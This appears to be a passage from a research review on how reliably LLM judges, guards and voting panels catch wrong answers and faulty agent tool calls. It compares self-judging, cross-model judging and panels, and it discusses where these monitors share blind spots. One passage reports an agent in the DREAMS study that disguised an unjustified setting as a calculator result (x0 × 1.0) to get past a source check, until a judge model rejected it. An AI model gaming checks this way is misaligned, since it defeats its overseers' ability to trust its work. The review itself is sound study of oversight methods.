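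Abstaining raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the models but had almost no benefit for Gemini. Out of 100 questions, Claude would pass 38 to a person, including 27 it would have answered correctly and 11 it would have answered incorrectly. Of the 62 it answered itself, about 7 or 8 would still be wrong. Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how harmful a mistake is compared with the time a person would spend on the extra questions.

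Much of the link between agreement and accuracy comes from difficulty, since agents both disagree more and fail more on hard questions. Developers can still use agreement for triage, because hard cases are the ones a person should see. However, the agents in the study only read documents and gave short factual answers. A developer can't simply run an agent three times if it sends emails, because each run could send them again.

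Mehta also asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, which amounts to self-judging. Across the three models tested, these ratings were close to useless for detecting wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Agreement across runs did better, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, but is still only a moderate signal.

An older result points the other way. In *Aviary* (2024), majority voting over runs by scientific agents raised accuracy by about 20 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers dropped runs in which the agent failed or said it was unsure, which may account for some of the gain. Multiple choice also removes the problem of deciding whether two answers match.

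### Mistakes that recur in every sample

Voting over repeated samples cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all mean the same thing as that answer. They counted these errors on trivia and science questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that pattern continues, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

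They then tested whether existing methods could tell self-consistent errors from correct answers. A method based on the variety of meanings among samples had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. This failure follows partly from the definition, because Tan and colleagues selected these errors for showing no variety. In a more informative test of self-judging, they asked each model whether its answer was true and used the probability of "True" as a score. The AUROC on the self-consistent errors was 0.53 to 0.75, so asking a model to check an answer it always gives helps only a little.

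A different model may be better able to notice such an error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On the other 90.4%, Llama may have answered correctly, given a different wrong answer, or made the same mistake in only some samples. Llama is also five times as large, so it may simply have learned more facts. The figure covers only this pair of models and doesn't measure how often Qwen repeats Llama's errors.

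Tan and colleagues used this difference between models to build what they call a cross-model probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer is wrong. They trained one on the model that wrote the answer and another on a second model that had read it, then combined the two scores:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{writer}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{reader}}$$

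A validation set determines the weight $\lambda$. When they trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on the other, adding the second model raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by between 0.05 and 0.10. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, they also compared different second models:

| Second model | Family | AUROC of the combined score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 0.836 |
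| Llama-3.2-3B | Different | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Different | 0.879 |

Using a model from a different family helped a little at each size, but using a larger model helped more. The method needs labelled examples and, like activation steering, access to the models' internals. It doesn't show that the second model would notice the error if simply asked for its verdict.

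Models make more confident mistakes on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fifty-three participants on a graduate computer science course had collected the samples, 50 per question, using questions from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a maths competition with whole-number answers. Agreement among the samples correlated with the correctness of the majority answer in every condition, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

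Samples from GPT-4.1, the largest model, agreed with each other the most, and the model had among the weakest correlations. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of the GPQA results. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement results, so a developer who accepted every GPT-4.1 answer with at least 80% agreement would accept a wrong answer about half the time. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate overall (52% against 48%), although its samples agreed less. When the mini model reasoned step by step, the error rate among its high-agreement results was 28%. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is not a reasoning model, so current models should make fewer such mistakes on these questions.

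Some of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than their content. Ding shuffled the four options on 48 questions and asked again. GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Repeating an identical prompt fifty times can't reveal this problem, because the options never move. It would probably make sense to vary the order between samples, for example by showing a car rental agent the list of cars in a different order each time.

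Ding also ran a smaller test with three Claude models and found more overlap in errors than Tan and colleagues had. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 were both wrong on 15 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, when about 5 would be expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-4.1 were both wrong on 12 and chose the same wrong option on 6, which could be chance. GPT-4.1 got roughly half of the 46 questions wrong, so Haiku shared about 40% of its errors and Opus about 25%, compared with the 9.6% for Qwen and Llama. Part of the difference must come from the format, because a question with four options has only three wrong answers. A few questions also seem to have the wrong answer in the key, so every good model will be marked wrong on them.

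More recent models still make confident mistakes. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (October 2026) tested two frontier model families on financial questions, presenting each question in several ways. Of all the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and 77.7% of those were identical in every variant. About 47% of all errors (60% × 77.7%) would therefore pass a filter that required complete agreement.

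Agreement between samples is more useful for reducing how many are needed. In Ding's data, stopping once the samples reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, with the same error rate.

### Asking a judge for its verdict again

All of these studies sampled answers. Sampling verdicts and taking a vote can help only if the judge sometimes gives different verdicts on the same question. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on pairs of chat replies and answers. For 17 of the judges, they repeated each question three to five times at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, the majority verdict matched the individual verdicts about 95% of the time. A vote could therefore have raised or lowered accuracy by at most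 about 5 points on average. Earlier work that they cite found that judges repeat their verdict as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1, so a vote has more to correct there, but each verdict is also less dependable.

How steady a judge was said little about how good it was:

| Judge on JudgeBench | Test-retest reliability | Verdicts that change when the answers swap places | Kappa with the correct labels |
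|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 36.7% | 0.289 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.974 | 2.2% | 0.875 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.933 | 10.5% | 0.606 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.878 | 15.6% | 0.715 |

Qwen3-8B was the most consistent of the judges but among the least accurate. On chat replies, it favored one position, whose share of wins was 19 points above an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also consistent but biased, with a test-retest reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 12.5 points. Repeating the question with the options in the same order does not reveal this bias, so a second verdict is more useful with the order swapped.

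Norman and colleagues also warn against quoting raw agreement with humans. On the chat replies, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 points for every judge, which they attribute to chance agreement. But chance can't explain the whole gap. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511, but at the one-third chance level they give, 84.9% agreement would produce a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably arises because their agreement figure leaves out replies that humans rated as ties, while kappa includes them. A kappa of 0.511 would correspond to about 67% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. About half of the gap would then come from ties and half from chance.

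They switched off or limited the judges' reasoning where possible, and none of the material involved tool calls. The closest evidence on agents is a small test in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), in which five judges read 20 agent trajectories three times each and named the step where the run went wrong. The two judges from OpenAI's GPT-6 generation named the same step all three times on 15 and 19 of the trajectories. The other three, which included GPT-5.5 and the older o3, did so on only 5 to 8. Counting answers within three steps of each other as the same hardly changed the totals, so most of their disagreements were between steps further apart than that.

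A developer using one of the less steady judges to find faulty steps should therefore run it more than once. Three passes would at least show whether its answers vary, though there may be no majority when it has dozens of steps to choose from. Voting would correct little with the steadier judges because they mostly repeat their answers, and any errors they repeat need a different kind of check. Repetition should also leave self-attribution bias in place, since a judge that sees the action as its own will see it that way in every sample.

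## Is a different model a more accurate judge?

A cross-model judge can catch bad calls that a self-judge misses, either because it is more capable or because it is equally capable but makes its mistakes on different calls. Developers often can't tell which reason applies, because they tend to pick a strong model as the second one.

Suppose models A and B each make 100 wrong tool calls, and each model then judges both sets. The table shows how many wrong calls each judge might catch.

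| | Wrong calls by | Caught by A | Caught by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| If B is more capable | A | 50 | 70 |
| | B | 50 | 70 |
| If they err on different calls | A | 50 | 70 |
| | B | 70 | 50 |

Either way, replacing A with B as the judge of A's calls raises the catch from 50 to 70, so a study of A's calls alone can't separate the two explanations. Having both models judge B's calls can, because B is the better judge of those calls if it is simply more capable, while A is the better judge if the models err on different calls.

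A fair test therefore needs the same calls for every judge, and judges whose ability is matched or at least measured. It also needs a new context for both judges. If A rated its calls in the conversation where it made them and B read them fresh, self-attribution bias would lower only A's score. The comparison that Wu proposed for suspicion also works for accuracy. If $\text{acc}(J,M)$ is judge $J$'s accuracy on calls by model $M$, the benefit of using a different model is

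$$\frac{\text{acc}(A,B)+\text{acc}(B,A)}{2}-\frac{\text{acc}(A,A)+\text{acc}(B,B)}{2}$$

In the table, this is 0 if B is more capable and 20 points if the models err on different calls.

### GPT-5.4 as a judge of its own plans

*AgentJudgeBench* has the closest direct comparison on tool calls, but only one of its six main judges, GPT-5.4, also wrote plans. The judges' prompt did not mark GPT-5.4's plans as its own. The table shows the alignment that Verma and colleagues report for GPT-5.4's hard plans.

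| Judge | Without the answer key | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.4 (self-judge) | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.8% | 80.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.5% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 77.6% |

Without the key, one of the other judges did better than the self-judge, one tied with it and three did worse. The five others averaged 79.5%, so replacing GPT-5.4 with one of them at random would have gained nothing on average. With the key, the self-judge scored highest.

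GPT-5.4 may have done well here only because it is a good judge in general. Its results on the other four agents' hard plans help to check this. Without the key, it was the best or joint best judge for each agent, beating Claude by 0.1 to 2.1 points. On its own plans it trailed Claude by 1.4 points, as one would expect if it had a blind spot for its own mistakes that Claude didn't share.

But the comparison with Gemini suggests the opposite. Gemini was within 0.3 points of GPT-5.4 on the plans of the two strongest open agents, but 1.4 points behind on GPT-5.4's own plans. If GPT-5.4 were generally bad at judging itself, it should have done worse relative to both other judges on its own plans. The differences are also small. The 95% intervals for Llama-3.3-70B's hard plans without the key are about ±0.7 points, and the method of averaging can shift figures by more than that.

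Alignment is also a crude measure for this question. A judge that gave everything full marks would score 72.9% on these plans, and two judges with equal alignment may have missed quite different errors.

### Is GPT-5.4 lenient about the order of its calls?

Verma and colleagues checked separately for self-preference by subtracting the scoring program's score from GPT-5.4's score on each metric. A positive number means GPT-5.4 gave the higher score.

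| Metric | GPT-5.4's own plans | Other four agents' plans |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | −0.026 | −0.080 to +0.040 |
| Argument names | −0.019 | +0.052 to +0.096 |
| Order | +0.172 | −0.066 to +0.008 |
| Coverage | −0.077 | −0.018 to +0.009 |
| Mean of the four | +0.012 | −0.024 to +0.034 |

The paper concludes that there is no overall self-preference, but it can't rule out a specific self-preference for order. Nobody can re-verify the signal, because the preview version of the model is no longer available.

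The mean is near zero only because the excess on order offsets the other three metrics, so it isn't very reassuring. But GPT-5.4 judged its own argument names and coverage more strictly than other models', which doesn't look like general favouritism.

The plans themselves may explain the +0.172. The scoring program marks down even harmless changes of order, as with the $184.73 purchase. If GPT-5.4 often wrote independent calls in a different order from the key, any sensible judge would give the order a higher score than the program did.

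The other judges' scores for the order of the same plans would test this. As its control, the paper instead uses one judge's average bias over all four metrics. That judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had a bias of +0.072 on GPT-5.4's plans and between +0.050 and +0.097 across agents. An average could hide an effect on order, as it does for GPT-5.4 itself. GPT-OSS-120B is also a poor choice of neutral judge because it is an OpenAI model, and Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B were lenient towards each other's failing code. The published dataset includes every judge's saved verdicts, so researchers could settle the question without calling GPT-5.4 again.

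### A second model's surprise

A second model can also provide an error signal without giving a verdict. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have one model answer a question and a second model, the verifier, read the question and answer in a single pass. The verifier writes nothing, and the program records the probability the verifier assigns to each token of the answer. If the first model claims that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, a verifier that predicts 1941 gives "1942" a low probability.

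Cross-model perplexity (CMP) turns those probabilities into one number. It is the perplexity formula used earlier for self-preference, applied to somebody else's answer:

$$\text{CMP} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ are the answer's tokens, and $p_v$ is the verifier's probability. If an answer has three tokens and the verifier gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, CMP is about 1.16. If the last probability is 0.01 instead, CMP is about 5.2.

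Cross-model entropy (CME) measures how unsure the verifier was at each position, whichever token the answer contained:

$$\text{CME} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w} p_v(w \mid x, y_{<t})\log p_v(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The inner sum runs over every token $w$ in the verifier's vocabulary. The two measures can differ. If a verifier puts almost all its probability on a different answer, its entropy at that position is close to zero, but its perplexity is high.

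Gorbett and Jana tested seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions: MMLU (multiple-choice exams), TriviaQA (trivia, with and without a passage to read) and GSM8K (school maths). The baseline is the first model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty while answering. The table gives the mean AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Questions | First model's own entropy | Better of the two cross-model signals |
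|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.727 (CMP) |
| TriviaQA with a passage | 0.732 | 0.743 (CME) |
| TriviaQA without a passage | 0.779 | 0.750 (CMP) |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.623 (CMP) |

The second model helps a lot on MMLU, slightly on two of the others, and not at all on trivia without a passage. Picking the better signal after seeing the results also makes the method look slightly better than it would in practice, since a developer would have to choose in advance.

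When Llama-3-8B scored OLMo-7B's answers on MMLU, CMP was about nine times as high on questions that only OLMo got wrong as it was on average across all other questions, including those that both models got wrong. CMP works when the verifier gives the wrong answer a low probability, so it misses errors that the verifier would have made too.

### Greater ability or different mistakes?

Gorbett and Jana also examined which of the two reasons explains the benefit. On MMLU, AUROC barely correlated with how much more accurate the verifier was than the first model (rank correlation 0.12, p = 0.71). They conclude that, for such questions, a model of the same size from another family verifies answers as well as a much stronger one.

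Models of the same size can differ in ability. One of the best pairs, with an AUROC of 0.896, was OLMo-7B checked by Qwen2.5-7B. The models are the same size, but OLMo answered 56% of the questions correctly and Qwen 72%. In every pair, the verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked, so the results don't show whether a different but weaker model would help.

On TriviaQA, the verifier's ability mattered (correlation 0.63, p = 0.03), which makes sense because a verifier has to know the right answer to recognise a wrong one. Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. When Qwen checked Mistral's answers, CMP had an AUROC of 0.42, slightly worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.847 on the same answers.

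Having the verifier answer the question itself worked better than having it read the first model's answer. For pairs more than five points apart in accuracy, checking whether the two models' answers matched had an AUROC of 0.898 on GSM8K, compared with 0.623 for CMP. On MMLU the two methods were nearly equal (0.756 and 0.749). Asking the verifier directly whether the answer was right did worst, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.60. These are small models, and today's judges are far better at telling whether an answer is right, but the results show that a second opinion from a weak model may help very little.

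Gorbett and Jana also use CMP to decide which questions to send to the stronger model. They measure the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that this recovers, averaged over all possible numbers of questions sent. Under their formula, random routing scores 0.5, not 0 as they describe it, because sending a random half of the questions recovers half of the gap. Against that baseline, CMP's score of 0.803 on MMLU is good, while its 0.628 on GSM8K is a modest improvement.

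The study did not test CMP on tool calls, and applying it to them would take some care because a call consists mostly of predictable text, such as the function name and the brackets. If the verifier gives 19 of a call's 20 tokens a probability of 0.99 and the crucial part of the vehicle ID a probability of 0.01, CMP is only 1.27, compared with 4.67 if the same unlikely token appears in a three-token answer. Scoring only the argument values would avoid this. On GSM8K, scoring only the final number was almost as useful for routing as scoring the whole solution (0.665 against 0.682).

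A harder problem is that several calls can be right. If the user has no preference among ten suitable cars, the verifier should assign a low probability to any particular one. For the same reason, comparing the agent's call with one written by a second model would raise false alarms wherever the agent has a free choice.

### Judges that checked tool calls in a laboratory's software

In *DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), agents run quantum-mechanical simulations of materials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 judges its tool calls before they run. In one run, an agent tried to use a precision setting of 80 that no test had yet justified. The system accepts only values with a recorded source, so the agent put the number through the calculator as $x_0 \times 1.0$ to make it look like a computed result. The judge detected the trick and rejected the call.

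On the harder of two tasks used to compare whole systems, all 26 essential steps succeeded with the guard, compared with 81% without it. But the guard also includes checks by ordinary code, and no version had Sonnet 4.5 judge itself, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the second model.

A separate test comes closer to the question. The researchers wrote rules for the judge and tried them on 145 scenarios modelled on calls from real runs. Each call was either valid or contained one planted defect, such as a value from the wrong kind of source. Five Claude models judged each scenario three times and took the majority verdict, with a warning counting as a catch. They made between 4 and 17 errors each. The paper gives this breakdown for three of them:

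| Judge | False alarms | Missed defects | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the agents, was among the five, so it got at least 128 of the 145 right. This suggests a self-judge with detailed rules and a new context can be quite accurate. However, the researchers planted the defects, and a model may easily spot planted defects but still miss its own mistakes.

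Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy comes from the rules, not the choice of model. The narrow range of accuracy partly supports this, since even the worst judge was right 88% of the time. But the worst judge made four times as many errors as the best, and all five models come from Anthropic. Wang and colleagues also refined the rules on the scenario suite itself, accepting a change only if the valid scenarios still passed and the defective ones still failed, so accuracy on new kinds of defect is probably lower.

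Sonnet 4.6 would be a better guard than Opus 4.8 if a missed defect were more than twice as bad as a false alarm, at least when the proportion of defective calls is the same as in this test.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Judges with the same overall accuracy can be good at different things. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that act on false assumptions about their situation. In one case, an agent has to privately message Mike and then Mark about their passwords. It fails to open Mark's chat, so Mike's chat is still on the screen, but the agent acts as if it had switched and sends Mark's details to Mike. The benchmark freezes the run just before such a decision and has a model generate the next action, which a judge scores 2 for faithful, 1 for incomplete or 0 for hallucinated.

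The researchers compared three judges with human labels on 160 of these actions.

| Judge | Agreement with humans on all actions | Agreement on hallucinated actions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 75.6% | 78.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.9% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.9% | 80.6% |

The judges' overall accuracy differs by only two actions out of 160. Claude detected clearly more of the hallucinated actions than the others did, so it must have made more mistakes on the other actions, perhaps because it gave zeros more readily. A developer who wants a guard against hallucinated actions would prefer Claude, but the overall accuracy doesn't show this advantage.

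The three models are old, and the table doesn't compare self-judging with cross-model judging, because o4-mini was not one of the agents under test. When Zhang and colleagues ran o4-mini twice more at temperature 1, it agreed with its earlier verdicts 84.9% and 81.9% of the time. Some of the disagreement between two different models is therefore due to chance, and these figures give a rough idea of how much.

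### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The argument for using a different but equally capable judge depends on models from different developers failing on different cases. Two large studies of exam-style questions suggest this is only partly true.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

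In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. The adjustment is needed because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. After the adjustment, models' mistakes still became more alike as the models became more capable. Judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, so a different model isn't necessarily a neutral judge.

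Making the same mistake as another model isn't quite the same as failing to catch it. Suppose model A writes 100 wrong calls, and model B would have written half of them correctly. If B would repeat A's exact mistake in 60% of the other half, it would get 30 of the 100 calls wrong in the same way. B will probably approve most of those 30. It has a fair chance of catching the other 70, although it may still accept a plausible call that it wouldn't have written.

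The overlap also depends heavily on the models and the task, as the contrasting results of Tan and colleagues and of Ding show. Neither study tested tool calls.

Judges of tool calls don't reliably agree more when they come from the same developer. With the answer key in the prompt, Verma and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.42 and 0.45 between GPT-5.4 and the two GPT-OSS models, about the same as GPT-5.4's 0.43 to 0.45 with the judges from Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. The pair that agreed most, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, had a kappa of 0.61 and came from different companies. Without the key, judges closer in size agreed more, which fits the idea that similar ability leads to similar verdicts.

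These kappas include agreement on correct verdicts, so they don't measure shared errors directly. Averaging all six judges' scores gives a further clue, since the average reached 79.5% on hard plans without the key, no better than GPT-5.4 alone at 79.8%. Verma and colleagues take this to mean that the judges fail on the same plans for the same reasons. Six judges that give full marks to nearly everything would also be expected to produce this result, but they too would let the same bad plans through.

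A developer can measure the overlap for a particular agent instead of relying on these averages. The test needs wrong calls that the agent really made, labeled by people or by checking the results. The developer finds the ones that the agent's own model approves in a new context, then counts how many of those the second model flags. If the self-judge approves 40 and the second model flags 10 of them, the two share 30 misses, and the second model is a much weaker safeguard than a developer might expect from its overall accuracy. Both judges should also see a sample of correct calls, since a second model could flag all 40 by rejecting everything.

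## Does a panel of models that vote independently do better than one judge?

Developers often can't tell in advance which second model will catch an agent's mistakes. With a panel, they may not have to choose, because they can ask three or four models separately and take the majority vote. Since they could also find the best of those models and use it alone, a panel is only worth having if it does better than its best member.

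There are two kinds of panel, scoring and solving. Suppose the car rental agent proposes vehicle 657356933. Each member of a scoring panel reads the proposed call and approves or rejects it. Each member of a solving panel reads the user's request and the list of cars, but not the agent's choice, and picks a car. The program then checks whether the agent's choice matches the most common pick. The most striking results come from solving panels, but a guard made of several models is normally a scoring panel.

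### Three small judges against GPT-4

In the 2024 paper *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga and colleagues at Cohere proposed replacing GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer, and the panel's verdict was the majority vote. The table shows agreement with human annotators on three sets of questions, measured by Cohen's kappa.

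| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel clearly beat GPT-4 but hardly differed from its best member. GPT-4's poor result on Natural Questions was partly due to the prompt, because telling the model not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725. The judges were given a reference answer, so they mostly had to match text, and the researchers left maths and reasoning to later work.

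The panel scored the models under test more fairly. On HotpotQA, the gap between its scores and human scores varied less from model to model, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. This consistency helps more with ranking agents than with deciding whether to run a call.

### Solving the problem instead of scoring the answer

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, a preprint by a single author, tested a solving panel on exam questions. The open model Qwen3-235B answered each question 12 times, and four methods then selected one of the 12 answers:

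- Self-scoring had Qwen rate each of its solutions from 0 to 10 and took the highest.
- Self-consistency took the most common answer.
- The panel consisted of DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, which each solved the question once without seeing Qwen's answers. The program selected the candidate that matched the most members.
- An oracle picked a correct answer whenever there was one among the 12, which is the best that any selection method could do.

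| Benchmark (questions) | Self-scoring | Self-consistency | Panel | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 (30) | 30.0% | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME-2025 (30) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 62.2% | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH-500 (500) | 93.2% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 95.9% | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (198) | 26.3% | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
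| MMLU-Pro (1,000) | 43.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The panel did best of the three practical methods on every benchmark. On AIME-2024 it found the right answer to 17 problems, compared with 11 for self-consistency and 9 for self-scoring. Self-scoring never clearly beat a count of Qwen's answers, perhaps partly because a scale from 0 to 10 leaves many solutions tied at the top.

However, the panel members each produced a new solution to the problem and never read a candidate, so this isn't a comparison of judges. The result fits Gorbett and Jana's finding that, with two small models on school maths, having the second model answer the question was more useful than having it read the first model's answer.

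Liu also let the panel answer directly. Four models (the three above and Qwen) gave one answer each, and the most common answer was right on 70.0% of AIME-2024 problems, compared with 43.3% for a majority vote over 32 samples of Qwen. Liu argues that the panel did better because different models make different mistakes, but it could also be because some of the other models are better at maths than Qwen. Leaving out Claude or Kimi lowered the panel's accuracy to 50%, while leaving out Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%.

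The gap also depends on which single model the panel is compared with. A majority over 12 samples of DeepSeek scored 63.3% on AIME-2024, two problems behind the panel. On AIME-2025, DeepSeek scored 53.3% and the panel 43.3%.

To separate the effect of ability from that of variety, Liu compared panels of distinct models with panels made by sampling one of those models repeatedly, and averaged the results over the models. Panels of distinct models scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME-2024, but the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points on AIME-2025 and GPQA. Liu accepts that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal, but argues that a developer rarely knows which member is strongest. That is a good argument for a new task, but a weaker one for a guard that the developer has already tested on labelled calls.

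Some of the scores are suspiciously low. The four-model panel answered only 36.9% of GPQA Diamond correctly, but GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, got 52% in Ding's data on questions from the same set. MMLU-Pro scores of about 45% also look too low for models of this strength. Liu gives the sampling temperatures but no token limit, and doesn't say whether the models could reason at length. A short limit or disabled reasoning could explain the scores.

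Grading may be another cause. Liu describes the GPQA grading as matching the letter of an option, yet the answer key for some questions contains free text such as "11.44 kJ/g". On six GPQA questions, all four models gave the same answer and were marked wrong, but two of those answers were right and only differed in format from the key. The same grader scored every method, so their order may hold, but the GPQA and MMLU-Pro figures are weak evidence until somebody reruns the tests with documented settings.

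### How often are all the members wrong together?

Liu measured the error correlation for three ways of building a panel. It averaged 0.68 among repeated samples of one model, 0.52 among three sizes of Qwen, and 0.47 among models from different families. The correlation was lower with several models than with one on all five benchmarks in this comparison, but the mixed-family panel had a lower correlation than the Qwen panel on only two of them. Without AIME-2024, which has 30 problems, both of those panels average 0.49.

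Liu also derives a formula for how often all the members agree on the same wrong answer, which no check for agreement can detect. It assumes that questions vary in difficulty, and that the more they vary, the more often the members fail on the same ones. Let $a$ be the members' average accuracy, $\rho$ their error correlation and $M$ their number. Let $s$ be the chance that a member who is wrong gives the one tempting wrong answer that others also tend to give. Then

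$$P(\text{all agree on one wrong answer}) = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k+j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

The product is the probability that all members are wrong, and $s^M$ is the probability that they then all give the tempting answer. For three members with an accuracy of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5, $k$ is 1 and the product is

$$\frac{0.2}{1} \times \frac{1.2}{2} \times \frac{2.2}{3} = 0.088$$

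The first member is wrong 20% of the time. When it is, the second is also wrong 60% of the time, and when both are wrong, the third is also wrong 73% of the time. All three are therefore wrong in 8.8% of cases, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. If a wrong member gives the tempting answer half the time ($s = 0.5$), all three agree on it in $0.5^3 \times 8.8\%$, or 1.1%, of cases. In the other 7.7%, their wrong answers differ, so the developer can see that something is wrong.

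A scoring panel doesn't get this warning. Liu didn't test the formula on verdicts, so applying it to them is an inference. An approve-or-reject question has only one wrong answer, so all members that are wrong give the same answer. This makes $s$ equal to 1, and the full 8.8% are unanimous mistakes. A majority of the three would be wrong in 18.4% of cases, hardly better than the 20% for one judge. Much of the appeal of solving panels would therefore not carry over to a guard that votes.

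Liu extended the formula to allow for several tempting wrong answers, then tested it on the seven benchmarks. It predicted the panel's accuracy with an average error of 2.8 points, although its prediction for AIME-2025 was 9.8 points too high. The formula counts ties as correct, which is one likely reason for such overestimates.

When models tend to give different wrong answers, unanimous agreement is strong evidence that an answer is correct. The four models agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On MMLU-Pro, they agreed on 48% of the questions but were right on only 70.2% of those.

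Liu's test on code is the closest to tool calls. Two programs counted as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on a shared set of about 25 inputs. All four models' programs agreed on 147 of 164 problems. The most popular program passed the held-out tests on 95.2% of those problems and 52.9% of the other 17. Its overall pass rate was 90.9%, below the best single model's 93.3%. A car rental system could make a similar comparison by running each model's proposed search and checking whether the searches return the same cars. It couldn't compare bookings this way, because running them would book the cars. Models that pick different cars may also all be right.

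### Do scoring panels beat their best member?

Hossain and colleagues tested a panel of three recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The judges picked the better of two replies on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known answers, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers the safety of chat replies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used nine judges from seven model families on three sets of language-inference questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each question, and their majority answer counted as correct.

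| Test | Panel's majority | Single judges |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 3 judges | 93.3% | 91–93% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 3 judges | 68.0% | 71% on average |
| MNLI, 9 judges | 72.0% | 71.8% (best) |
| SNLI, 9 judges | 77.7% | 84.2% (best) |
| AlphaNLI, 9 judges | 88.7% | 91.2% (best) |

None of the five panels clearly beat its best member, and on PKU-SafeRLHF the vote was less accurate than an average member. The nine-judge panel lost two comparisons by a clear margin, but these are somewhat unfair because the best judge is known only afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI but was right only 68.3% of the time on MNLI. Using it for both instead of the panel would have raised accuracy by 6.5 points on SNLI and lowered it by 3.7 on MNLI.

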